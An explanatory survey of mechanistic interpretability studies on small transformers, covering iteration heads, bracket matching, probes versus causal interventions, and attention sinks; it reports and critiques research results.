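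Other researchers measure agreement instead of proving it. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts 77 rules from a graph network trained on Cora, a set of linked research papers, and these agree with the network on 90.7% of test cases. An earlier method produced 318 rules that agreed on 78.6%. On PubMed, another benchmark, 31 rules reached 99.9% agreement. These rule sets are short and cover far more than the rules from Neural LP or DRUM did, but they aren't guaranteed to match the network on new data.

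A network can make no mistakes on a test set and still have learned the wrong rule. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) extracts logical formulas from small trained networks and checks them against the intended rule. For twelve networks that had made no mistakes on validation or test data, the checker could not determine whether the formulas matched the rule. The researchers looked more closely and found that two of the twelve had learned the wrong rule. Both were supposed to classify objects by the number of their outgoing links. Their extracted formulas failed on objects that should have qualified, in one case because of a condition about colour. The networks made the same mistakes when the researchers ran them on these objects.

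## Chain-of-thought transformers that process one input per step

Neural Programmer and Neural LP run a fixed number of steps and pass each result to the next step inside the network. A language model can instead write out intermediate results before its answer, as a chain of thought. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) studied this process in very small transformers. They first worked out a circuit that would solve the tasks, then compared it with the attention weights the networks had learned.

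### A loop written out as tokens

In these tasks, the network goes through a list of inputs and updates a state after each one. If x(t) is input number t, the new state is

s(t) = F(s(t−1), x(t)), starting from s(0) = 0

Only the function F differs between tasks:

| Task | New state s(t) | States for the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | x(t) | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Parity | s(t−1) + x(t), mod 2 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
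| Polynomial | s(t−1) × x(t) + 1, mod 11 | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

"Mod 11" means the remainder after division by 11. The parity state is 1 when the list so far contains an odd number of 1s. The network receives the inputs and an end-of-input marker, then writes the states in order, one per step, each as a single token.

Without the written states, the network would have to produce the final state in a single pass. A two-layer transformer has only two rounds of attention per pass, too few for 32 updates that each depend on the one before. Writing each state lets the network do one update per pass and use the new state as input to the next, so a shallow network can run a long loop. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes the same limit and workaround for transformers in general.

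Some loops can be computed in fewer sequential steps. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. The models learned something close to an associative scan, which combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. In principle, this handles 32 swaps in five rounds instead of 32. Some models first used an easily computed feature to rule out some of the possible answers.

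### The predicted circuit

Cabannes and colleagues call their circuit an iteration head, although it uses two attention heads, one in each layer:

1. The first head puts its weight on the end-of-input marker and copies the marker's position.
2. The first feedforward network, together with the second head's query and key matrices, works out which input comes next: current position − marker position + 1.
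3. The second head puts its weight on that position and copies the input there.
4. The second feedforward network combines this input with the previous state.

No head has to fetch the previous state, because it is the token at the current position and already in the running vector. For the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, the inputs are at positions 1 to 4 and the marker is at position 5:

| Current position | Previous state | Position to fetch | Input | New state |
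|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (marker) | 0 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

At position 9, the same subtraction gives 5, the marker's position, which would be a natural signal to stop. Only the fourth operation in the circuit depends on the task.

### The learned attention maps

The trained networks had two layers, one attention head per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. Cabannes and colleagues report generating 1,024 random sequences for training and as many for testing at each length from 1 to 32, but the total they give (16,384) would cover only 16 lengths. They trained the networks for 1,000 passes over the data.

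They printed the attention weights for a parity sequence of 29 inputs as two grids, with a row for each position and a column for each position it can attend to. In the first layer, every row from the marker onwards has its weight in the marker's column, which makes a vertical line. In the second layer, the weight moves one column to the right with each row, which makes a line parallel to the main diagonal. Both lines are where the circuit predicts they should be. For a given length, the weights hardly changed from one list of inputs to another.

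This regularity makes it easy to see what each step fetches, but the weights reveal very little about what it computes. Copying and parity call for the same two lines, although parity needs the previous state and copying ignores it. The weights also don't show which steps have no effect on the final state. In parity, an input of 0 leaves the state unchanged, but the second head fetches that 0 like any other input. In the polynomial task, an input of 0 makes the new state 1 whatever came before, so the earlier steps no longer affect the final state, much as after a "reset" in Neural Programmer.

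On the polynomial task, Cabannes and colleagues compared this design with a two-layer network that gave the final state directly and a one-layer network that wrote out its states. The two-layer network that wrote out its states clearly did best across a range of vector sizes and maximum lengths.

The results for parity were more mixed. With vectors of 32 numbers and lengths up to 32, the network without written states did better than the one with them, and a one-layer network also learned to write correct states. The order of the inputs doesn't matter for parity, so a network can weight them equally and compute the answer from their total. But larger networks without written states tended to overfit the training data.

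### The transfer test

If the attention heads only fetch information, a transformer that has learned one task should be able to learn another by changing only its final computation. Cabannes and colleagues trained a transformer on copying, then retrained only its second feedforward network on parity. The transformer reached 100% accuracy on parity in fewer than 20 passes over the data.

This is strong evidence that attention fetches the inputs and the feedforward network computes the new state. A feedforward network processes each position separately, so everything it received about the inputs must have come through attention that the transformer had learned for copying. The previous state must also have been available to the feedforward network, although copying doesn't require it. But the test doesn't show that a transformer trained on parity from the start divides the work in the same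 way. In more general settings, the second head's value and output matrices also helped compute the new state, as did the matrix that turns the final vector into a token.

The fetching circuit also speeds up learning. In an experiment with lengths up to 16, networks trained from scratch took about 1,000 passes to learn parity. Networks first trained for 200 passes on the polynomial task learned parity in fewer than 300 passes in total.

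The transfer test does not show whether the network depends on the two bright lines or on small weights elsewhere in the grids, so Cabannes and colleagues changed the attention weights directly. Accuracy remained perfect when they set all weights outside the two lines to zero. It fell to nearly chance when they removed either the first head's focus on the marker or the second head's focus on the next input.

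Activation patching could provide a stricter test by checking for a particular wrong answer. Suppose we replace the first head's output at position 7 in the example with its output from a run in which the marker was at position 6. The subtraction would then give 2 instead of 3, so the network should fetch 0 instead of 1 and write 1 instead of 0. Few kinds of damage would produce exactly these errors, though many could reduce accuracy on parity to chance.

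### Less regular patterns in smaller networks

Subtracting positions is hard to learn when the vectors are short. Cabannes and colleagues measured how closely networks followed the predicted circuit by counting how often the expected position received more than half of the attention weight. The first head almost always attended mostly to the marker, except when the maximum length was very small. The second head's weights varied more, even between networks with similar settings.

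In some small networks, the second head attended only to every other input. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that the first layer had copied each input to the position after it, so that position 4, for example, held both x(3) and x(4). If so, someone reading the attention weights at step 3 would conclude that the network had skipped ahead to the fourth input, when it was retrieving the third. A larger network with three layers and two heads per layer learned a similar circuit but spread it over several heads and layers.

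### Fetching the next item in later work

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that ordinary training can produce this kind of fetching in a one-layer transformer. Their inputs are clauses such as b = g(a), meaning that applying the operation g to a gives b. The network has no information about positions. It presumably doesn't need a second layer because the variable's name identifies the next clause, so it has nothing to subtract.

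The learned weights form two diagonal bands, one on the most recently written value and one on the clause to apply next. The previous state is therefore visible in these weights, unlike in those of the iteration head. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) builds the same division into a theoretical model, in which attention selects an operation and the feedforward network applies it to the state.

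In Huang and colleagues' network, generalization to problems longer than those in training depends on how sharply the attention weights concentrate. If exactly one operation leads from any value to any other, the weights concentrate sharply and the network can solve much longer problems. If several operations lead from one value to the same other value, irrelevant clauses receive some of the weight, and the network can solve problems only up to a constant multiple of its training length.

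Full-sized language models show a similar pattern when they list items one by one. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records scattered through a long text. When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B answered directly, certain heads spread their attention over all the records. When the models first listed the records in a reasoning trace, some heads put most of the attention they gave to records on the next one to list. Disabling these heads raised the failure rate for the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Disabling random heads in the same layers raised it by 10 and 7 points.

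Shan and colleagues also ran a patching test, copying the internal state from the end of one listed item to the end of the item before it. If the state tracks progress through the list, this should make the model skip a record. Qwen skipped one in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 in control trials. The copied state also contained information about the record itself, so the models may have been following the record's identity rather than a count.

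### Multiplication written out in steps

Every step applies the same rule in the tasks of Cabannes and colleagues, but long multiplication mixes several kinds of step, and carries can pass through many digits. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers to multiply two multi-digit numbers. The network got no answers right when it wrote only the result. Accuracy rose to 80.2% when it first wrote the product for each digit of the second number, and to 99.6% when it also wrote its answers starting from the last digit.

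For the simpler task of multiplying by a single digit, Qiu and colleagues interpret three heads as each doing one job: multiplying digits, handling carries, or passing carries further along. They tested this by replacing each head's output with its average. Replacing the output of the head assigned to a job raised the loss on examples that required that job from almost 0 to between 5.6 and 7.8. Replacing the output of either of the other two raised it to between 0.3 and 1.3, which they call a minor impact. But if they measured loss with natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 1.3 means the network typically gives the right digit a probability of only about 0.28. So the heads specialise, but each job evidently depends on more than one of them.

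Written steps help only if the network can complete each one in a single pass. The six-layer network in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) got every multi-digit multiplication wrong because it had to sum as many as nine numbers at once. For 983 × 43, it wrote six correct partial products, which add up to 42,269, but gave their sum as 43,992. With a better choice of steps, the networks in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) exceeded 99.8% accuracy on multiplications of 8 to 16 digits.

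A network can also learn from written steps and later work without them. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) gradually removed the steps from a two-layer network's training data. The network learned to multiply four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, while the same network trained without steps stayed below 1%.

The network's attention weights form a tree. First-layer heads attend to pairs of digits and store information about their products at earlier positions, and second-layer heads retrieve it from there. To produce the third digit from the right, for example, a second-layer head attends to the position of one digit of the second number, where the first layer has stored information about two of the required products. Someone who looked only at the second layer would conclude that the network was using that digit alone. Bai and colleagues inferred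 the tree from average attention maps. They supported it by changing input digits and by decoding running sums from the network's internal values, but they did not test it by blocking branches.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer network on the same task without any written steps. Putting spaces between the digits raised its best accuracy from 1% to 89%. They used patching to find the carry, replacing the vector at the space before a digit with the one from an example with a different carry. For the fourth digit from the right, the output changed to match the copied carry in 46% of cases when they patched after the third layer and 84% after the fifth. They did not identify the attention heads that move the carry to that space.

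Satariyan and colleagues avoided written steps because the computation would then be in the output, with "nothing left to find inside the network". That assumes the network uses what it writes. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, using three language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and then their sum. Hong and colleagues changed one partial product at a time by up to 9 and checked whether the new sum reflected the change exactly. If it did so for neither product, they concluded that the model had recalled the answer instead of adding.

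They then tried to predict the outcome from attention alone. For each model, they used training examples to choose the five heads whose attention to the partial products best matched the test results. On new examples, the predictions matched the test results in 73% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 78% for Gemma-2-9B and 65% for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen, this was no better than always predicting that the sum follows the altered product, which would have been right about 66% of the time.

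Qwen3-14B was more accurate than Qwen3-8B (80.5% against 76.3%), but its sums followed the altered products less often, in 45.6% of cases. It more often wrote correct partial products without depending on them for the answer.

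## Bracket matching and symbolic instructions: attention readings tested in small transformers

Cabannes and colleagues predicted a circuit, found it in the attention weights and confirmed it by removing parts of the pattern. In 2026, two groups similarly tested more demanding readings of attention. One network had to find the bracket that should close next, and the other had to apply an instruction defined in its prompt. The bracket study also decoded information from the network's internal vectors, but much of it seemed not to affect the network's predictions.

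### Finding the bracket to close

In a balanced string, brackets close in the reverse of the order in which they opened, so `([{}])` is valid and `([)]` is not. Programs check this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its matching closing bracket appears. The top of the stack is the most recent bracket still open, and it alone determines which closing bracket may come next.

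| Token | ( | [ | { | } | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth afterwards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Top of the stack afterwards | ( | [ | { | [ | ( | empty |

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer to predict the next token in strings of nested brackets. Each step is one token. The basic task had 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models chose the right closing bracket 98.2–100% of the time when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

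In the first layer, the attention weights are spread over many positions. In the second, whenever the model has to choose a closing bracket, at least 98% of the weight falls on the top of the stack, compared with about 1.3% if all positions were weighted equally. The obvious reading is that the model does a stack lookup, finding the most recent unclosed bracket and writing its partner.

### What probes could decode

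A probe is a small model, often just a linear formula, that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's internal vectors while the network stays fixed. A probe may find information that the network never uses, or pick up something that merely correlates with the quantity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a sufficiently flexible probe can even succeed by exploiting noise.

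Sharma and colleagues probed the output of the second layer for depth and for distance, which is the number of links between two brackets in the tree formed by the nesting. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and true values:

| Quantity | Ordinary strings | Longer strings | Deeper strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Distance | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

A probe for the bracket on top of the stack was right every time on all three kinds of string. The probe for distance made larger errors than always predicting the average would, even on ordinary strings. Depth was easier to decode in models trained on harder strings, where the probe explained 71–89% of its variation.

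### Removing directions and blocking attention

A linear probe points to certain directions in the network's vectors, and researchers can subtract the part of each vector that lies along them. Removing the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in the models trained on harder strings. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed increasing numbers of directions from vectors of 64 numbers and compared the results with removing random directions:

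| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, probe's directions (points) | Accuracy lost, random directions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Blocking attention to the top of the stack had a far larger effect. Knockout raises all the remaining weights by the same factor, as *WISH* (2026), a study of vision-language models, derives:

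new weight = old weight / (1 − blocked weight)

Suppose the string so far is ( [ ] and the head puts an attention weight of 0.98 on "(", 0.012 on "[" and 0.008 on "]". Blocking "(" divides the other two weights by 0.02, so "[" gets 0.6 and "]" gets 0.4. The head now passes on a blend of two brackets that had received almost no weight.

In four models trained on harder strings, this knockout lowered long-distance accuracy by an average of 96.7 percentage points. Subtracting each model's loss from its original accuracy shows what was left:

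| Bracket types | Maximum depth | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Guessing the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 14 | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 18 | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The remaining accuracy is almost exactly what random guessing among the bracket types would give, so the knockout evidently removes the information about which type is open. The model may then be guessing at random or copying the type of another bracket that the knockout has amplified. Accuracy can't distinguish the two, because with 20 types either would be right about one time in 20.

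*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports a similar failure in a trained language model. After the prompt "< u , v", the model gave the closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating two small components lowered this to 0.046 and shifted probability to other closing marks, such as ")". The ablation apparently removed information about the bracket's type but not about whether one was open.

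As a control, Sharma and colleagues blocked a random position, which reduced performance by only 1.4 points. If the random position could be the top of the stack, it would be about 1.4% of the time at these lengths, which is enough to explain the whole loss. The control is weak, however, because most positions receive almost no attention weight to begin with.

Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to find when an opening bracket's type reaches the position that predicts the closing bracket. They changed the opening bracket's type so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, then copied vectors from the original run into that position. Vectors from before the second layer's attention never restored the right answer, while vectors from after it always did. They point out that copying the later vectors had to work, because from there on the output depends only on the copied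 vector. The failure with the earlier vectors is more informative because it shows that the first layer had not brought the bracket's type to that position.

### Why removing depth and distance did so little

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models don't need the depth and distance directions in the running vector. They fitted the probes to the output of the second layer, and their description suggests that they removed the directions there too. If so, the attention had already fetched the opening bracket, and the model no longer needed depth or distance to find it. The experiment would then not show whether the model needs those directions earlier.

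They also removed the same directions from the queries and keys that determine the second layer's attention weights. Removing 8, 16 and 32 dimensions lowered the weight on the top of the stack by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89, so the decodable geometry seems to help determine where the attention goes. But they don't report a comparison with random directions for this test, so some of the effect may be damage that removing any directions of the same number would cause.

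The probe itself can also be at fault. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse the weight that a linear probe gives to each of the independent directions in which a network's vectors vary:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the direction + penalty)

The penalty, if there is one, discourages large weights. Suppose the network uses a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, and ignores another with variance 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the ignored direction. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.01.

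Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by decoding people's birth years and then transferring the decoded direction's value from one person to another. The transfer brought the predicted decade no closer to the second person's when the probe had no penalty, but roughly halved the squared error when the probe had a penalty chosen for its effect on the output. Checking a probe on new data doesn't always expose the problem. In a small transformer, the probe without a penalty decoded its target about ten times more accurately on new data than the penalised one, yet changing its directions barely affected the output.

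The depth probe in the bracket study had a fixed penalty. When Sharma and colleagues restricted a probe to the ten directions in which the vectors vary most, it explained 8% of the variation in depth, down from 44%. Most of the depth information the probe uses therefore lies in low-variance directions. This may be why removing random directions, which overlap more with the high-variance ones, did so much more harm.

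### Other ways to match brackets

A network can also match brackets without a stack-like attention pattern. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a two-layer transformer can match them with equal attention on every position if the contributions of matched brackets cancel out. In ( [ ], the contributions of "[" and "]" cancel, leaving only those of "(" and a start marker, and the feed-forward network can work out the type of the remaining bracket.

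Wen and colleagues also trained small transformers on strings with two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention maps were mostly not stack-like. On one test string, maps from different training runs differed by 2.20–2.27 on the paper's measure, not far below the 2.85 for random maps.

The bracket models of Sharma and colleagues were more consistent, but in one training run the lookup formed in the first layer instead of the second. They found similar variation among four networks trained to make a verb agree with its subject despite distracting nouns in between. Blocking attention to the subject in the second layer reduced three of the networks to chance. The fourth also received some of the information through the first layer and failed badly only when they blocked both connections.

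A single head can have a backup too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we block either position with value 1, all the weight moves to the other and the output stays the same. It drops to 0 only if we block both. Edin and colleagues found cases of this kind in every input they tested, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the language model and dataset.

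### Following an instruction defined in the prompt

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a transformer that follows symbolic instructions. In its prompts, some letters stand for colours and others for instructions that rearrange the colours. For example, a prompt might contain:

- the question A S B
- the colours A = red, B = blue and D = pink
- an example of the instruction: B S D = pink blue pink

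In the example, S gives the colour of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again, so A S B produces blue, red, blue. An encoder processes the prompt, and a decoder writes one colour per step. Each has two layers, with eight heads per attention block. The model correctly answered 94% of prompts whose combinations of colours and instructions had not occurred in training.

Tang and colleagues describe the algorithm in three stages. They call them unbind (express the example as a list of places), rebind (attach those places to the symbols in the question) and produce (write the colours in that order). For the first output colour, the attention steps are:

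| Stage | Attention | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Unbind | "pink" in the example attends to D and S | D is in third place |
| Rebind | B in "B = blue" attends to B in the question | B is in third place there |
| Rebind | "blue" attends to B beside it | blue belongs to third place |
| Produce | the decoder attends to the first "pink" in the example | the output needs third place |
| Produce | the decoder attends to "blue" | the colour blue |

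The decoder then repeats the last two operations for each further colour. According to this reading, it takes a place in the instruction from the position of "pink" and gets the colour from elsewhere, although someone who saw only the attention to "pink" might expect it to write "pink".

Tang and colleagues identified the heads with two kinds of ablation. They tested whether a head was sufficient by keeping it and replacing the others with their averages, and whether it was necessary by removing only that head. They needed the necessity test for the heads that attend from "pink" to D and S, because neither is sufficient alone. This is presumably because the model works out D's place by comparing its position with that of S.

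They then swapped the position information of A and B as it passed to the colours, while leaving the decoder's position query unchanged. If the algorithm is right, the head that selects the output colour should now attend to "blue" where it previously attended to "red", and vice versa. It did, and randomly shuffling the position information did not produce this systematic shift.

The effect on the output was weaker, with accuracy falling from 94% to 76%. If the swap had fully controlled the output, nearly every answer to a question with two differently coloured symbols would have been wrong. Two other heads also contribute output colours, and removing any single head made little difference. The reading therefore describes a circuit that can do the task, but the model has other ways to reach the same answer.

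Other results support the idea that the model handles instructions as lists of places. Probes could not identify which instruction a prompt contained, as expected if the model has no separate representation of each instruction. Moving the instruction symbol from second place to first, as in S A B, reduced accuracy to chance. A larger version with three layers in the encoder and decoder, trained on instructions with up to five symbols, reached 96.0% accuracy and had a similar circuit.

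### When probes suggest the wrong route

Probes and causal tests disagreed more clearly in an arithmetic study by Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*. Their transformers received a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and returned that digit of N written in base B:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder after dividing 15 by 16 is 15. Three ten-layer transformers averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that were not in the training data.

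The formula suggests a procedure in stages. At the position of D, probes decoded two intermediate values, B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the rounded quotient with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. These scores don't establish that the network computes the quotient there and passes it to the output, because probes could already decode the same quantities to a substantial degree before training, when the network's weights were random.

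Blocking attention from the output positions to D in all ten layers reduced accuracy to 32.1%. Blocking it in only the last six layers left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in the last nine reduced accuracy to 35.1%. The network evidently relies on information from D in the early layers.

To find out what that is, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions receive from D with those from a donor prompt, which differed from the original prompt in one number and had a different answer.

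| Donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

Suppose the donor has N = 100 instead of 255, so its rounded quotient is 6. If the output positions took the quotient from D's position, the answer would change from 15 to 6. The answer never changed in this way. D's position passes on only information about D, even though probes can decode the quotient there.

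N and B reach the output mostly by separate routes. When Darade and Thorat kept only about 28% of the possible attention routes between positions, accuracy was still 93.4%. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, so the network may still compute the quotient there.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could decode many task variables, but removing the probes' directions had about as much effect as removing random directions. Given the results of Emneby and colleagues, this could reflect either the network or the choice of probe.

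### Same weights, different procedures

An attention map can look the same under both possibilities in each row of this table:

| Possibilities | Intervention that can separate them |
|---|---|
| The network needs the position it attends to, or has a backup | Block the position, then block it together with likely backups |
| The position supplies one quantity, or another that is also decodable there | Copy its keys and values from prompts that differ in one respect |
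| A head selects an item by its place, or by its identity | Swap the places and keep the identities |
| Information arrives in this layer, or was there already | Copy vectors from before and after the layer's attention |
| A decoded quantity helps direct attention, or is a by-product | Remove it from the queries and keys, with random directions as a control |

Attention weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a head raises or lowers the score of a token it attends to. The copying head that Todd and colleagues found in their algebra network does both. When the prompt repeats an equation, the head attends to the earlier answer and raises its score. When a letter in the question leaves every other letter unchanged, the same head attends to earlier equations that show this and lowers that letter's score. Another head raises the scores of both letters in the question, so the remaining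 letter ends up with the highest score. Todd and colleagues tested this by adding a false equation that made an ordinary letter look as if it left others unchanged, and the copying head then lowered that letter's score.

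## Attention sinks: heavy weights that carry little information

Many heads in large language models put most of their attention weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured the share of heads in three Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. It was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. The first token is often only a marker for the start of the text, so someone relying on these weights alone would conclude that a meaningless symbol is the main input to many heads.

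Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in 2023. According to Barbero and colleagues, Xiao's team found that a model processing a long text through a sliding window of recent tokens performs well only if the sink tokens stay available. The model therefore depends on these tokens, even though they carry almost no information.

### Why the first token

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head assigns weight even when no token is relevant. Placing that weight on a token whose value vector has a very small norm is harmless, because the head's output is then close to zero.

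The first token suits the role of attention sink because every later position can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that early layers also give this vector a few extremely large entries. Normalisation then makes the vector nearly the same whatever the token is. In the seven Llama and Qwen models they examined, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced these large entries when placed first. A head can learn queries that match this almost constant vector.

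The large entries help form sinks but are not essential. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and gave one of them an extra normalisation step. The largest entry fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of heads with a sink hardly changed (46.0% and 44.7%).

### Weight times length

Suppose a head has only two items to attend to:

| Item | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length of the result |
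|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.9 | (0.04, 0.03) | (0.036, 0.027) | 0.045 |
| "Paris" | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |

The start marker has nine times the weight, but "Paris" contributes about eleven times as much. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes this calculation as a general measure, called norm-based analysis:

contribution of item j = ‖weight of j × f(x(j))‖

Here ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector, and f(x(j)) is the item's value vector after the head's output matrix transforms it. Judged by its weights, the head in the example attends to the start marker, but its contributions show that it passes on a little of "Paris".

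If the sink's value vector is exactly zero, the head's output is

output = (1 − weight on the sink) × weighted average of the other items

The more weight the head then puts on the sink, the smaller its output. At a sink weight of 0.9, the output is a tenth of what it would otherwise be, and at 0.99 it is a hundredth.

Barbero and colleagues use both attention weights and value vectors to interpret a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so the head seems to follow an if-else rule, copying something after an apostrophe and otherwise doing almost nothing.

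Length is also an imperfect measure. Two long contributions can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long contribution may be the same for every input, in which case it carries no information about the input.

### Finding inactive heads

A head is inactive on an input if replacing its output with zero doesn't change the result. It resembles a no-op step, except that the rest of the layer may still be working. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such heads in 14 Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It compared 12 measures, including the average weight on the first token and the average length of the head's output. Some measures compared a head with others in the same layer. For each measure, the researchers zeroed the heads it marked as inactive and tested the model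 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

The table gives the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original:

| Model | Chosen by first-token weight | Chosen by the best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The last column slightly overstates the results because it uses whichever measure worked best for each model. Still, one measure, output length relative to the layer's average, came first for 8 of the 14 models and in the top three for 13.

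First-token weight was an especially poor way to identify inactive heads in OLMo-2. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at only 0.077 to mark 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive on MMLU. The other 85% gave the first token even less weight, so few of this model's inactive heads can have had a strong sink there.

A strong sink does not make a head inactive either. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token a weight of at least 0.8, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero only 17% of that model's heads without losing more than 1% of its accuracy. The two studies used different prompts, but the gap is large. As the "Paris" example shows, a head can do useful work with a tenth of its attention weight.

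*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports seemingly contrary evidence. Removing heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B showed that those with the strongest first-token sinks consistently had little effect on MMLU accuracy. But removing a single head is a weak test, because backup heads can compensate and small losses can add up across many heads.

### Idle on one input or on all of them

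Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to zero separately for each input, so a head they zeroed for one question may have been active for the next. The 12% average therefore does not mean that one could permanently delete 12% of the heads.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B (layer 16, head 25) that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code from GitHub. Zeroing its output made the model much worse at predicting code, but the head would have seemed useless if tested only on Wikipedia.

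The apostrophe head switches on and off within a single sentence, so its average output over a text could be tiny even though it matters at a few positions. To show that a head is idle everywhere, a researcher would have to remove it permanently and test the model on a wide range of inputs, including rare kinds of text.

### A no-op, a brake or a by-product

The most direct explanation of sinks is that they let a head contribute nothing. Their short value vectors support this, but the best causal evidence comes from vision transformers. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, changed the value vectors of sinks in trained models. For one group of sinks, setting the value to zero changed the network's final vectors very little, while inserting an ordinary value or blocking attention to the sink changed them much more. We would expect this result if these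 sinks serve to contribute nothing.

A second group had value vectors of ordinary length and added roughly the same vector to every position. Zeroing these values changed the final vectors substantially, but replacing them with the sink's value from a different image had a much smaller effect. Their contribution was therefore large but mostly unrelated to the image. Norm-based analysis would rank these sinks as important without showing that their contribution is closer to a constant.

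Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks slow the mixing of information between positions. Each attention layer does some of this mixing, and after many layers the positions' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. In their analysis, the products of attention weights along all routes between two tokens limit how strongly one token can affect the other, and weight on a sink makes those products smaller.

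"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" tests whether attention sinks limit how far a change in one word spreads through a model. In Gemma 7B, the effect of changing a word, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further when the start marker was removed. However, removing the marker may damage a model in other ways. In the paper's small models trained with the marker always in first place, removing it eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The Gemma result therefore can't isolate the effect of the sink.

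Their training experiments avoid this problem. They trained models with about 120 million parameters on equal amounts of text but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became much more common in longer contexts, where attention can mix information from more tokens. The models reached similar losses.

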